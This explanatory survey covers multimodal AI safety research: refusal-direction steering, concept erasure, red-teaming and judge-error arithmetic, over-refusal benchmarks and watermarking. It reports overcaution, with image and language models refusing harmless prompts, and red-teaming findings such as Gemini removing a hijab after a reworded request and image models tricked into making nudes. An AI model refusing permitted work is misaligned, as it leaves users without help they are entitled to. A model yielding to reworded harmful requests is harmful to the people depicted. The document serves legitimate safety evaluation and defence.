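The researchers also measured attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to a layer's output. In the layers that control refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention paid to text, while harmful parts of an image received 3.0% of the attention paid to the image. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because an image usually takes up far more tokens than a short question.

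The usual refusal direction is the average activation on harmful text minus the average on ordinary inputs. Adding it made the models more likely to refuse all kinds of requests. Xiao and colleagues therefore took the average activation on harmful text that the model had refused and subtracted the average on risky image-and-text requests that it had failed to refuse. At a few layers just before those that control refusal, this new direction affected risky requests much more than ordinary ones. They then froze the model's weights and trained the direction to keep its effect on risky requests and lose its effect on ordinary ones.

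On a benchmark where neither the picture nor the text is harmful on its own, unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model had not started refusing everything. On another set, which pairs unsafe pictures with harmless text, attacks still succeeded 64.5% of the time, down from 92.5%.

One of the tests for lost abilities is weak evidence because the researchers used all of its questions as ordinary examples when training the direction. Qwen3-VL's score on a separate test, MME, barely changed, from 2,390 to 2,389. Unlike MARS, this method also needs risky pictures (300 in these experiments), so it loses much of the convenience of working from text.

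### From reading pictures to making them

All of these models take images as input and reply in text. The experiments show that the refusal direction changes those replies, but they don't show that it would also control an image the model generates. For generators that can't refuse, such as Stable Diffusion, the nearest equivalent is a direction from unsafe to safe content, which changes what the image shows.

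Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, found such a direction in a language model and transferred it to image generators. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair differ in one respect. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a man lying still on a city sidewalk, and the unsafe prompt describes a bloodied corpse in the same place. The direction v is the average activation on the safe prompts minus the average on the unsafe ones.

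The generator's activations have different coordinates, and often a different number of them, so v can't be copied across directly. The researchers ran 27,000 harmless captions and other texts through both the language model and the generator's text encoder, and fitted a map T from one set of activations to the other. They then rescaled the result:

v_target = β × ‖v‖ × T(v) / ‖T(v)‖

Here β is the typical length of the target's activations divided by the typical length of the source's. If the target's activations are twice as long, a direction of length 3 is scaled to length 6. The researchers multiply this vector by a chosen strength and add it to the encoder's activation for every token of the prompt. They need no unsafe examples from the generator.

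The table shows the share of images that were unsafe across 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, with the FID on ordinary captions in brackets (lower is better). The direction came from Llama 3.1, and the researchers mapped it with either ridge regression (a linear fit) or a rotation. For comparison, they computed a direction in each generator's own encoder.

| Generator | Unmodified | Random vector | Own direction | Llama, ridge | Llama, rotation |
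|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 30.7% (29.2) | 28.1% (31.8) | 8.5% (35.3) | 11.0% (35.5) | 3.8% (34.4) |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 28.6% (34.5) | 29.9% (36.6) | 9.6% (43.5) | 12.4% (42.4) | 3.5% (49.1) |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% (31.5) | 22.2% (42.1) | 16.3% (34.6) | 17.1% (33.9) | 8.7% (43.1) |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% (31.7) | 17.1% (45.8) | 9.1% (42.1) | 10.5% (42.2) | 0.2% (73.5) |

With the ridge map, the direction found in text worked almost as well as the generator's own. The rotation removed more unsafe content but usually reduced image quality more, and on Z-Image it more than doubled the FID. Directions from Mistral and Qwen3.5 gave broadly similar results.

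The random vectors show how much of the improvement comes from merely disturbing the prompt. They did almost nothing on the two FLUX models, so the direction itself must matter there. On Qwen-Image and Z-Image, they removed over 40% of the unsafe pictures but clearly reduced quality. The ridge-mapped direction still removed more unsafe pictures and reduced quality less.

Poppi and colleagues steered only the text encoders, so their experiments support a narrower claim than their conclusion that safety structure transfers across modalities. FLUX uses T5-XXL, a model trained on text, and Qwen-Image and Z-Image use members of the Qwen family of language models. They therefore transferred the direction from one model's representation of a prompt to another's, and the denoiser, the part of the generator that draws the picture, then generated the image from the altered representation as usual.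 This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the denoiser represents harm the way a language model does.

The same applies to their video test on Wan2.2, where they also steered the text encoder. Unsafe output fell from about 75% at a steering strength of −3 to about 7% at a strength of 5. This drop overstates the improvement over the unmodified model, because a negative strength pushes the prompt towards unsafe content. The classifiers also checked only four frames per video.

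### Switching off features in the text encoder

A direction for nudity may also carry information about people in general. Sparse autoencoders can help separate the two. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation e as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

e ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … , with at most K of the z values different from zero

Researchers had mainly used sparse autoencoders to interpret language models. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, trained them on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To remove a concept, they find the features it activates most strongly and weaken only those that the concepts they want to keep don't also activate. If "nudity" activates features 4, 9 and 17 and "person" activates 4 and 22, they weaken only 9 and 17. The method also uses the autoencoder's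 reconstruction error to judge whether a prompt contains a removed concept, and leaves other prompts alone.

After Tian and colleagues removed 50 celebrities at once, a face detector recognised none of them in the output. On 10,000 prompts from real users that were not used in training, the FID between the edited and original models' pictures was 0.91, compared with 9.46 for one version of ESD. In a test for nudity, a detector found 18 exposed body parts, down from 743 before the edit. An automated search for prompts that restore nudity succeeded 12.6% of the time, compared with 76.1% for ESD.

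The autoencoder is an added block in the text encoder, so anyone who runs the model themselves can take it out. The denoiser keeps everything it learned about the removed celebrities.

### Directions inside the denoiser

*DTVI* (2026) also intervenes in the denoiser, because unsafe meaning that survives in the encoded prompt can influence every denoising step and gradually build up in the image. For each unsafe category, it computes a direction at each denoising step and cross-attention layer, then weakens the part of the activation along that direction.

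Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025), in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, did something similar in video generators and made the change permanent. This is the refusal-vector method whose edits Deng's team could identify from the weights. It starts with five pairs of prompts, such as a woman with blonde hair and the same woman naked, and averages the differences between the denoiser's activations. With r̂ as the resulting direction, the correction is:

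x_new = x − λ × (x · r̂) × r̂

This is the steering formula for refusal with the sign reversed. At λ = 1 it removes the component along r̂ completely, and activations that lack that component stay unchanged. The researchers build the correction into the next layer's weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

The average share of unsafe videos fell from 48.9% to 12.6% on Open-Sora and from 68.1% to 9.9% on ZeroScope. For pornography, the unrefined vector lowered the rate from 44.7% to 18.0%. Refining it to avoid directions that also vary among neutral prompts, such as those about dogs or trees, lowered the rate to 13.4%. Values of λ well above 1 visibly corrupted the video.

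Given a prompt for a nude man, a model edited with this "refusal" vector generates a clothed man instead of refusing. Facchiano and colleagues computed the vector in the video model itself, so the method from language models (average, subtract, project) works in a denoiser. There is still no evidence that a direction found in a language model would work there.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

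A refusal direction could work in both kinds of network if they organised their activations in similar ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that networks increasingly do, which they called the platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it, pictures and text are partial views of one underlying reality, and models converge on a common representation of it as they improve.

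Huh's team tested this with 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each pair, they found the ten nearest pictures in the first model and the ten nearest captions in the second, and counted the overlap:

score = (number of neighbours the two lists share) / k, with k = 10

The score, averaged over all pairs, is 1 if the two models always agree and about 0.01 if they agree only by chance. More capable language models scored higher.

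The hypothesis also drew on measures that compare all the similarities in a dataset at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that such scores rise with model size even for unrelated networks. Longer activation vectors produce more accidental similarity, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They correct for both effects by shuffling the captions many times, repeating the whole analysis, and finding a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is:

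s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

The correction turns a raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25 into 0.2. With this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The researchers found the same contrast when they compared video models with language models. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

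Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also question the neighbour score in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With only 1,024 items, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, and two models can agree on them simply because nothing more similar is available. When the researchers searched 15 million items, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more items to choose from, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Two models of the same modality kept agreeing as the collection grew, so its size alone doesn't explain the drop. The researchers conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

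Other objections concern what the similarity means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of it may be spurious correlation. Shuffling the captions controls for similarity that arises by chance, but both models could still pick up the same quirks in how people choose and describe pictures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share structure but argues that there is no reason to treat it as a deeper reality behind the data.

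### What similarity predicts about safety

A safety direction can transfer between two models as long as it separates harmful from harmless inputs in both, even if the models don't converge on a shared representation of reality. Agreement on broad categories may be enough for gore or nudity, which would fit the results on steering text encoders. It is less likely to be enough for a request whose harm depends on a detail, such as an innocent question that a photograph makes dangerous. Neither Gröger's nor Koepke's team tested safety, so applying their findings to safety directions is an inference.

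Shared structure also doesn't make safety training carry over from text to images automatically. The five captioning models could refuse harmful text, and their activations separated safe from unsafe images once the shared visual component was removed. Yet before steering, they refused between 0.2% and 22.9% of the unsafe images, because their training had not connected that separation to refusal. In the gun example, the model likewise identified the firearm and helped anyway.

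A single network can have this problem too. Janus-Pro, for example, could draw features that it couldn't identify in words, a failure called modal aphasia. A similarity score averaged over ordinary captions would be unlikely to reveal such a gap.

Janus-Pro would also allow a more direct test than any of these studies. Researchers could compute a refusal direction from its text replies and add it while the model handles requests for pictures. They could let the model choose its first token and measure whether it refuses more often. They could then insert the marker that opens an image and check whether the same direction makes the picture safer or only lowers its quality. Repeating the test with a random vector of the same length would show how much of any improvement in safety comes from damage to the picture.

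## Red-teaming text, image and video generators

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model break its rules, in order to measure and repair its safeguards. Most figures for unsafe output in studies of concept removal, data filtering and refusal directions come from such tests. These figures depend on the generator, on which requests the testers sent and on how they judged the outputs.

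### The testing loop

The basic procedure is the same for text, images and video. Testers start with rules about what the model must not produce. They write or collect requests that might lead it to break those rules, send them to the model, and have a person, a classifier or another AI model judge whether each output breaks the rules. The share of outputs that do is the attack success rate. Developers then fix the weaknesses and test again with new requests, since a model can learn to refuse the old ones without becoming safer in general.

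Testers may target a bare model or a complete product with filters around it, and the two can give very different rates of forbidden output. The rate also depends on what the testers count. Suppose they generate four videos for each request, and each video independently has a 10% chance of breaking the rules. Then 10% of videos break the rules, but about 34% of requests produce at least one that does.

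The judge is the part that changes most with the type of output. A language model can judge a written reply, but judging a picture requires a model that can process images. Violence and nudity are usually obvious from the picture alone. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *OVERT*, a benchmark for image generators, that a picture that violates someone's privacy may look harmless until the judge also reads the prompt, so they gave their judges both. However, a judge that sees the prompt may condemn a harmless picture because the prompt was bad. Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also included the prompt in *T2VSafetyBench*, a benchmark for video generators, but told the judge to base its decision on the video frames.

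### How a judge's mistakes distort the rate

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures, of which 20 (2%) are harmful. The judge flags all 20, but also flags 5% of the 980 harmless pictures, which adds 49. The testers therefore report a rate of 6.9%, more than three times the true rate, and about 71% of the flagged pictures are harmless.

In general, if p is the true rate, s is the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags:

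reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

These mistakes also hide progress. If the developer halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 6.9% to about 6.0%. The distortion matters much less when the true rate is high. With the same judge, a true rate of 50% would be reported as 52.5%.

Testers can have people label a sample of outputs to estimate s and f, then solve for the true rate:

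p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.069 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 2%. When the true rate is low, a small error in f can change the result substantially. If the testers believed that f was 4% instead of 5%, they would calculate a true rate of 3%.

Using several judges can reduce false alarms. Cheng and colleagues had three vision-language models assess each picture and took the majority verdict. If each judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless pictures, and their mistakes were independent, a majority would wrongly flag only 0.7%, or about 7 pictures in the example instead of 49. Models trained on similar data probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real benefit is likely to be smaller.

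Measurements of refusal also contain errors. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes a detector that counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "self-care" and "harm reduction", which can appear in helpful answers. The paper therefore treats its rates of unnecessary refusal as upper bounds.

A small number of tests gives an imprecise failure rate, even if every output is judged correctly. Reuters sent 43 prompts to the chatbot Grok and got sexualised images from 29 of them, or 67%. If these prompts were a random sample of similar requests, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 80%. The rate was lower than in an earlier batch, and Reuters could not tell whether the model or policy had changed or whether the difference was random. The difference between products was much clearer,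 because ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined to produce any images from identical or nearly identical prompts.

### Harmless parts that make a harmful video

Many video generators accept a starting picture along with a text prompt. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 392 pairs of pictures and prompts that could lead to harmful videos. In most of the paper's published examples, the picture and the prompt each look harmless. For instance, a picture of two presidential candidates and a request to make them hug could produce a convincing video of something that never happened.

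One study tested two safety filters, one that reads the prompt and one that examines the starting picture. Used separately, the filters failed 80% of the time across seven of the ten categories. The text filter caught 35% of the self-harm prompts and none of the misinformation prompts. A filter that considers the prompt and picture together, or one that checks the finished video, could catch combinations that both filters miss.

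GPT-4o scored how unsafe the resulting videos were, and the average scores ranged from 17.1 for Runway's Gen-3 Turbo to 44.5 for the open model CogVideoX. Gen-3 Turbo rejected some requests, but it was also worse at following instructions. It scored 46.9 for quality, compared with 66.8 for CogVideoX, and struggled to make a coherent video of a person dancing. Its low unsafety score is therefore partly due to a lack of ability. All five models in the test are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current products.

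### Harm that appears only across frames

Miao and colleagues collected 4,400 prompts in 12 categories for T2VSafetyBench, a video safety benchmark. Real users wrote 2,325 of them, GPT-4 wrote 1,230, and automated attack methods produced the other 845. Researchers still use the benchmark as a reference. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026), for example, takes its approach to measuring harmful video from T2VSafetyBench.

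One category, temporal risk, has no equivalent in still images because it arises when frames that look harmless individually form a harmful sequence. In one example, a billboard shows the first half of a swear word and then the second half. A judge that looks at one frame at a time would miss this.

Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4 one frame per second of each video, all at once, so it saw about four of the 96 frames in a four-second clip at 24 frames per second. They argue that this was enough because videos from the models of the time changed only gradually. Clips with faster action or more cuts may need more frames, which would make them more expensive to judge.

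Sixty volunteers also watched the full videos, with at least three people rating each one. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.826 with GPT-4's, but the correlation was 0.889 for temporal risk and only 0.602 for disturbing content. GPT-4 rated 73.4% of the disturbing-content videos from the generator Pika as unsafe, compared with 97.8% for the volunteers. For politically sensitive videos from Stable Video Diffusion, GPT-4 rated 70.2% as unsafe and the volunteers 49.6%. Errors in opposite directions like these partly cancel out in the overall averages.

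The table shows the share of videos that GPT-4 rated as unsafe in four categories.

| Model | Safety filter | Pornography | Gore | Violence | Temporal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika | Prompt only | 22.3% | 95.2% | 54.3% | 81.3% |
| Gen2 | Video only | 0.4% | 0.0% | 63.6% | 10.1% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Prompt and video | 0.1% | 19.4% | 56.8% | 2.7% |
| Open-Sora | None | 49.2% | 57.4% | 95.9% | 3.7% |

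The two models with filters on the finished video produced much less pornography and gore, but more than half of their videos in the violence category were still unsafe. Open-Sora had no filter, yet it had one of the lowest rates for temporal risk. Miao and colleagues explain that it and two other models were too weak to generate the changes over time that this category requires. They expect the risk to grow as video generators improve.

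Attack success rates on the same benchmark are higher in more recent results. *TrajShield* (2026) reports an average of 70% across six video models, with the highest rate, 90.71%, for Kling. The paper's defence lowered the average to 15.64%. In 2024, the four models averaged between 40% and 54% by GPT-4's ratings. The two sets of results come from different models and attack settings, so they don't show that video generators in general have become less safe.

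Judge error would also affect the results differently with and without the defence. If the judge caught every harmful video but wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, the true averages would be about 68% without the defence and 11% with it. This correction barely lowers the reported average without the defence but cuts the average with it by more than a quarter.

Testing is generally less advanced for video than for text. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes safeguards for video generators as far less developed than those for language models, and existing safety benchmarks as too narrow. *VMDT* (2025) introduces a video benchmark covering safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy and robustness, the same five dimensions as DecodingTrust for language models and MMDT for image models. This shared structure makes it easier to compare types of output, although the prompts and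 judges still have to differ.

### Refusing harmless requests

Testers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, because a model that refused every request would never produce anything harmful but would be useless. OVERT measures over-refusal in image generators with 4,600 harmless prompts that contain sensitive words or subjects, and includes 1,785 harmful ones for comparison. For example, DALL-E 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro both refused a harmless prompt for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft.

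Cheng and colleagues started with harmless requests from a language-model dataset and had Gemini 2.0 Flash turn most of them into image prompts. This made some of the requests harmful. For example, a question about what forgery is and how it works became a request for a picture of someone forging a signature on a cheque, which they counted as harmful and removed. Other requests described nothing that could be drawn until the language model added visual details. When people checked 100 prompts per category, they agreed with more than 92% of Gemini's "harmless" labels.

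The benchmark includes only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. This selection makes the benchmark demanding, but it also means the refusal rates don't show how often models refuse ordinary users' harmless requests.

The table gives average results for the tested models, using 1,800 of the harmless prompts. A safe response to a harmful prompt is a refusal or a picture that most of the judges rated harmless.

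| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, where 1 would mean that both measures put everything in the same order. The five averages in the table give only 0.7, so the higher figure probably comes from results for each category, as in the paper's chart of the trade-off. If so, it partly reflects differences between categories. Most of the models refused many sexual prompts, both harmless and harmful, which would raise the correlation even if no model were more cautious overall than another.

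The two DALL-E rows also suggest that over-refusal depends heavily on the system around the generator. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the website used the same kinds of filter as the developer interface but with stricter settings. The website responded safely to 15 percentage points more of the harmful prompts but refused 33 points more of the harmless ones.

However, a safer generator doesn't always refuse more harmless prompts. The developer version of DALL-E 3 was safer than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and also refused fewer harmless prompts. For illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones (72.5% versus 58.4%). A system that reacts to particular words could produce this pattern.

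Cheng and colleagues also tried having a language model reword the harmless prompts. This cut refusals on the ChatGPT website from 74% to 3% in the illegal-activities category. But only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning, which means many users would have received an image they had not asked for.

Language models show a similar trade-off. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests from OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark for language models. The models answered in text, with and without a blank image attached.

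| Model | Harmless refused, text only | Harmless refused, blank image | Harmful refused, text only | Harmful refused, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% | 23.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 76.9% | 92.5% |

The blank image contained no information about the request, but it made all three models refuse more requests of both kinds. This fits the finding by D'Incà and colleagues that almost any image pushes a model's activations towards refusal. Adding irrelevant text also raised Gemma's refusals of harmless requests, to 29.6%, which was higher than with the blank image. A developer who measures over-refusal with text alone could greatly underestimate it for users who attach pictures.

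Over-refusal also varies widely among current image models. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 44% of prompts about race, and it repeatedly refused neutral prompts, including one about Bangladesh's social environment toward women. These refusals also make the two models' stereotype scores harder to compare, because the averages cover different sets of prompts.

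*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests models on designing interactive stories, found mistaken refusals in both image and text generation. GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for escaping from a mental hospital. The language model Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts after its safety system classified them as cyber threats. Some refused prompts were accepted on a second attempt, so a test that sends each prompt only once can misstate how often a model refuses.

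### What developers' own tests can show

In OpenAI's red-teaming of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the shares of safe outcomes in standard and thinking mode differed by 0.1 percentage points. With 3,112 prompts, that is about three outcomes, too few to show that either mode is safer.

Measuring a very low failure rate also requires a very accurate judge. Most of OpenAI's hateful-imagery prompts for the larger Images 2.5 model led to a safe picture. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of those pictures would report a failure rate of several percent, even if no forbidden picture got through. OpenAI's reported rate was far lower, so its judge must have wrongly flagged fewer pictures, or people must have corrected its errors. The low rate doesn't show how many forbidden pictures the judge missed.

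A company's test set also contains only the requests its testers thought of. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), researchers reported in October 2026 that they could still get recent image models from OpenAI and Google to produce forbidden images. A model can score very high on a fixed set of prompts and still fail this way, because an attacker can keep trying new prompts until one works.

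### When the rules leave something out

Red-teaming usually measures whether a system follows its rules, so it can miss harm that the rules don't cover. For example, in October 2026 the Guardian asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman (Young, 2026, *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*). ChatGPT and Grok did so, but declined to remove the dress from another AI-generated picture of a woman. Claude replied that it could not edit images.

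The newspaper ran the tests after a French politician posted an altered picture of a real Muslim woman without her hijab and long-sleeved dress. It was unclear which software had produced that picture. ChatGPT's explanation for its decisions was that removing a dress would expose the woman's body, while removing a hijab changes a head covering. A later response acknowledged that exposing the hair of someone who wears a hijab can seriously violate her privacy or religious practice.

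A test that checked only for nudity would count both of ChatGPT's decisions as correct. A more accurate judge or a stronger filter would not change that result, because the problem is what the rule forbids. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate told the Guardian that such edits may not clearly break platform rules but are still harmful.

Gemini's behaviour looks more like a failure of enforcement. It first refused to remove the hijab on the grounds that it could not alter someone's appearance without consent. It made the same change after the Guardian reworded the request, even though the same objection applied.

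A chatbot's explanation is weak evidence of its developer's policy, since the model can produce a plausible reason after the fact. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic declined to comment. The Guardian made only a few requests, so its test shows that the gap exists but is too small to measure how often it occurs.

Rules written for text may overlook this harm, because a sentence describing a woman without her hijab is unlikely to expose her the way a realistic edited photograph can. ChatGPT and Gemini also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit, although Gemini initially refused to remove the turban. A company could forbid all edits that remove religious clothing, but this would also block a woman editing a picture of herself or a film-maker changing an actor's costume. Testers would need to include legitimate requests like these to measure how much over-refusal the new rule caused.

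## Watermarking text, images and video

A watermark helps a detector determine later whether a particular company's model produced an output. It does not stop a forbidden output before anyone sees it, which is the purpose of filters and refusals.

Every generator makes random choices, and most watermarks added during generation replace those choices with ones that look random but depend on a secret key. A language model makes a random choice at every token, and a diffusion model makes most of its random choices when it draws its starting noise.

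### Favouring green words

In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a watermark that favours a secret half of the vocabulary. Before the model chooses each token, a program combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. It adds a fixed amount δ to each green token's score, and the model then draws a token as usual. At δ = 2, the odds of drawing a green token rise about 7.4-fold, so a 50% chance becomes 88%. The split changes with the previous token, so the watermark doesn't favour the same words throughout the text.

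The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It works out the colour of each token and counts the green ones. In unmarked text, about half of the n tokens are green by chance, with a standard deviation of √n / 2, so the test is:

z = (green tokens − n/2) / (√n / 2)

A 200-token text with 130 green tokens gives z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.2. If each token's colour were an independent coin toss, fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. The same share of green tokens in a 50-token text gives only z = 2.1, so short texts are hard to judge. Repeated phrases always get the same colours, so the detector should count each repeated pair of tokens only once to avoid distorting the score.

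### A pattern in the starting noise

In the same year Yuxin Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced Tree-Ring, a watermark for diffusion models. Tree-Ring treats the starting noise as a sum of waves and sets the strengths of some of them to form a secret pattern of concentric rings. The model then removes the noise as usual to produce a picture. To test a picture, the detector runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings. Rotating the picture also rotates the waves, but the rings look the same after rotation.

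A later method, Gaussian Shading, hides a message in the starting noise. Each number in ordinary noise is equally likely to be positive or negative. The program encrypts the message into random-looking bits, then draws a positive number for each 1 and a negative number for each 0. The numbers still follow the usual bell curve, so the model can use them like any other noise.

Running a generator backwards recovers the noise only approximately. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that typically only about 90% of the noise values come back with the right sign, even when the picture hasn't been edited.

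The text and image marks also differ in whether a detector can locate them. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, point out that a detector can show the ring pattern in the recovered noise but can't pick out the tokens that make up a green-list watermark. Any green token could have appeared in unmarked text, and only the total number of green tokens is unusual.

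### One code for text and images

The green list and the ring pattern were invented separately, but pseudorandom error-correcting codes, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn proposed for language models in 2024, work for both text and images. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. That redundancy creates patterns that anyone could notice, and a pseudorandom code hides them from anyone without the key.

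One version works as follows:

1. The developer draws up a secret list of checks. Each check names a few positions in a long string of bits, such as 3, 17 and 90, and requires an even number of ones there.
2. For each output, a program draws a new random string that passes the checks and flips a few of its bits. Without the list, the string looks like a series of coin tosses.
3. The generator uses this string in place of its own random choices.
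4. The detector recovers as much of the string as it can from the output and counts how many checks it passes. An unrelated string passes about half.

If a share e of the bits has flipped at random and each check covers t bits, the expected share of passed checks is:

(1 + (1 − 2e)ᵗ) / 2

With three bits per check, a string with 10% of its bits flipped passes 76% of the checks. With half of its bits flipped, it passes 50%, the same as an unrelated string.

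For text, the program writes each token as a series of bits. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) explains that the program makes each bit agree with the code as often as it can without changing the model's probabilities. Let p be the probability that the model's next bit is 1, and let m be the smaller of p and 1 − p. The program writes a 1 with probability p + m if the code bit is 1, and with probability p − m if the code bit is 0. Code bits are 0 and 1 equally often, so the average probability of writing a 1 is still p. If p is 0.5, the text copies the code bit exactly. If p is 0.1, the program writes a 1 with probability 0.2 when the code bit is 1 and never when it is 0, so the text agrees with the code 60% of the time.

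Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song applied the idea to Stable Diffusion. Each code bit sets the sign of one of the 16,384 numbers in the model's starting noise. A sign is positive with probability exactly 0.5, so every code bit goes in unchanged. The code works on the same principle as in text, but reading it back required a new step, because a detector can read tokens directly from a text but has to estimate the starting noise from a picture.

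### Undetectable and distortion-free

Researchers use two terms for watermarks that do not harm the output. A watermark is distortion-free if a single marked output, averaged over all possible keys, has exactly the same distribution as the model's unmarked output. It is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell marked from unmarked output, even given many examples. Undetectability is the stronger guarantee, which matters because a company normally uses one key for a very large number of outputs.

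The green list provides neither. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and each is on the green list for half of the keys. At δ = 2, the first word's probability averages 0.83 over all keys, so the watermark makes the model choose the less likely word more often.

Gaussian Shading is distortion-free for a single picture, but if the developer reuses the same key and message, every picture starts from noise with the same signs. In *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026) generated 60 pictures for each of 60 prompts and found that Gaussian Shading reduced the variety among pictures for the same prompt by 9.1%, while Tree-Ring left it almost unchanged. A pseudorandom code avoids this problem by drawing a new string each time. Its undetectability depends on the unproven assumption that no efficient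 program can solve a certain kind of equation system in which some answers are wrong.

### Predictable text leaves little room

A distortion-free watermark cannot change a token that the model gives a probability of 1. If the model gives the most likely bit a probability of 0.99, 49% of the code bits are wrong before anyone edits the text. An image generator's starting noise has 16,384 signs that the watermark can set, even when the prompt is for a plain white wall.

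Earlier undetectable schemes that survive edits therefore need text with a lot of randomness, and larger vocabularies require more. Mazor and colleagues lowered this requirement. Their scheme needs only a fixed share of the tokens in a long passage to carry one bit of randomness each, as much as a fair choice between two words. They prove that the mark then survives the replacement of just under half of the tokens, but the proof covers only random replacements. Extending it to random deletions takes a further assumption, and the one used so far requires tokens to be more independent of each other than they are in ordinary writing.

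Randomness also limits what else a watermark can reveal. Some developers would like to know which user produced a text, as well as whether a model wrote it. Li and colleagues prove that for distortion-free schemes the number of tokens needed is roughly:

n = log(N / δ) / h

Here N is the number of users, δ is the accepted risk of accusing an innocent user, and h is the average randomness per token, in natural-logarithm units. With a million users, a risk of one in a thousand and h = 1, about 21 tokens are enough. With h = 0.1, as in very predictable text, it takes about 207. The proof assumes nobody has edited the text, so real cases would need more tokens.

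### What editing does to each mark

Paraphrasing a text replaces its tokens, and each new token is green only by chance. If someone rewords half of the 200-token text in the earlier example, the expected number of green tokens falls from 130 to 115 and z falls to 2.1. The loss can be larger because each token's colour depends on the token before it, so replacing one word can also change the colour of the next.

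Cropping or compressing a picture can change nearly every pixel, although image edits rarely replace anything outright. Francati and colleagues tested the pseudorandom code on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and measured how many noise signs were recovered incorrectly after different edits. The last column shows the result of the formula above with three signs per check.

| Edit | Signs that come back wrong | Checks passed |
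|---|---|---|
| None | about 10% | 76% |
| Noise, blur or colour changes | up to 26% | 56% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 32% | 52% |
| Slight crop, then resizing | about 50% | 50% |

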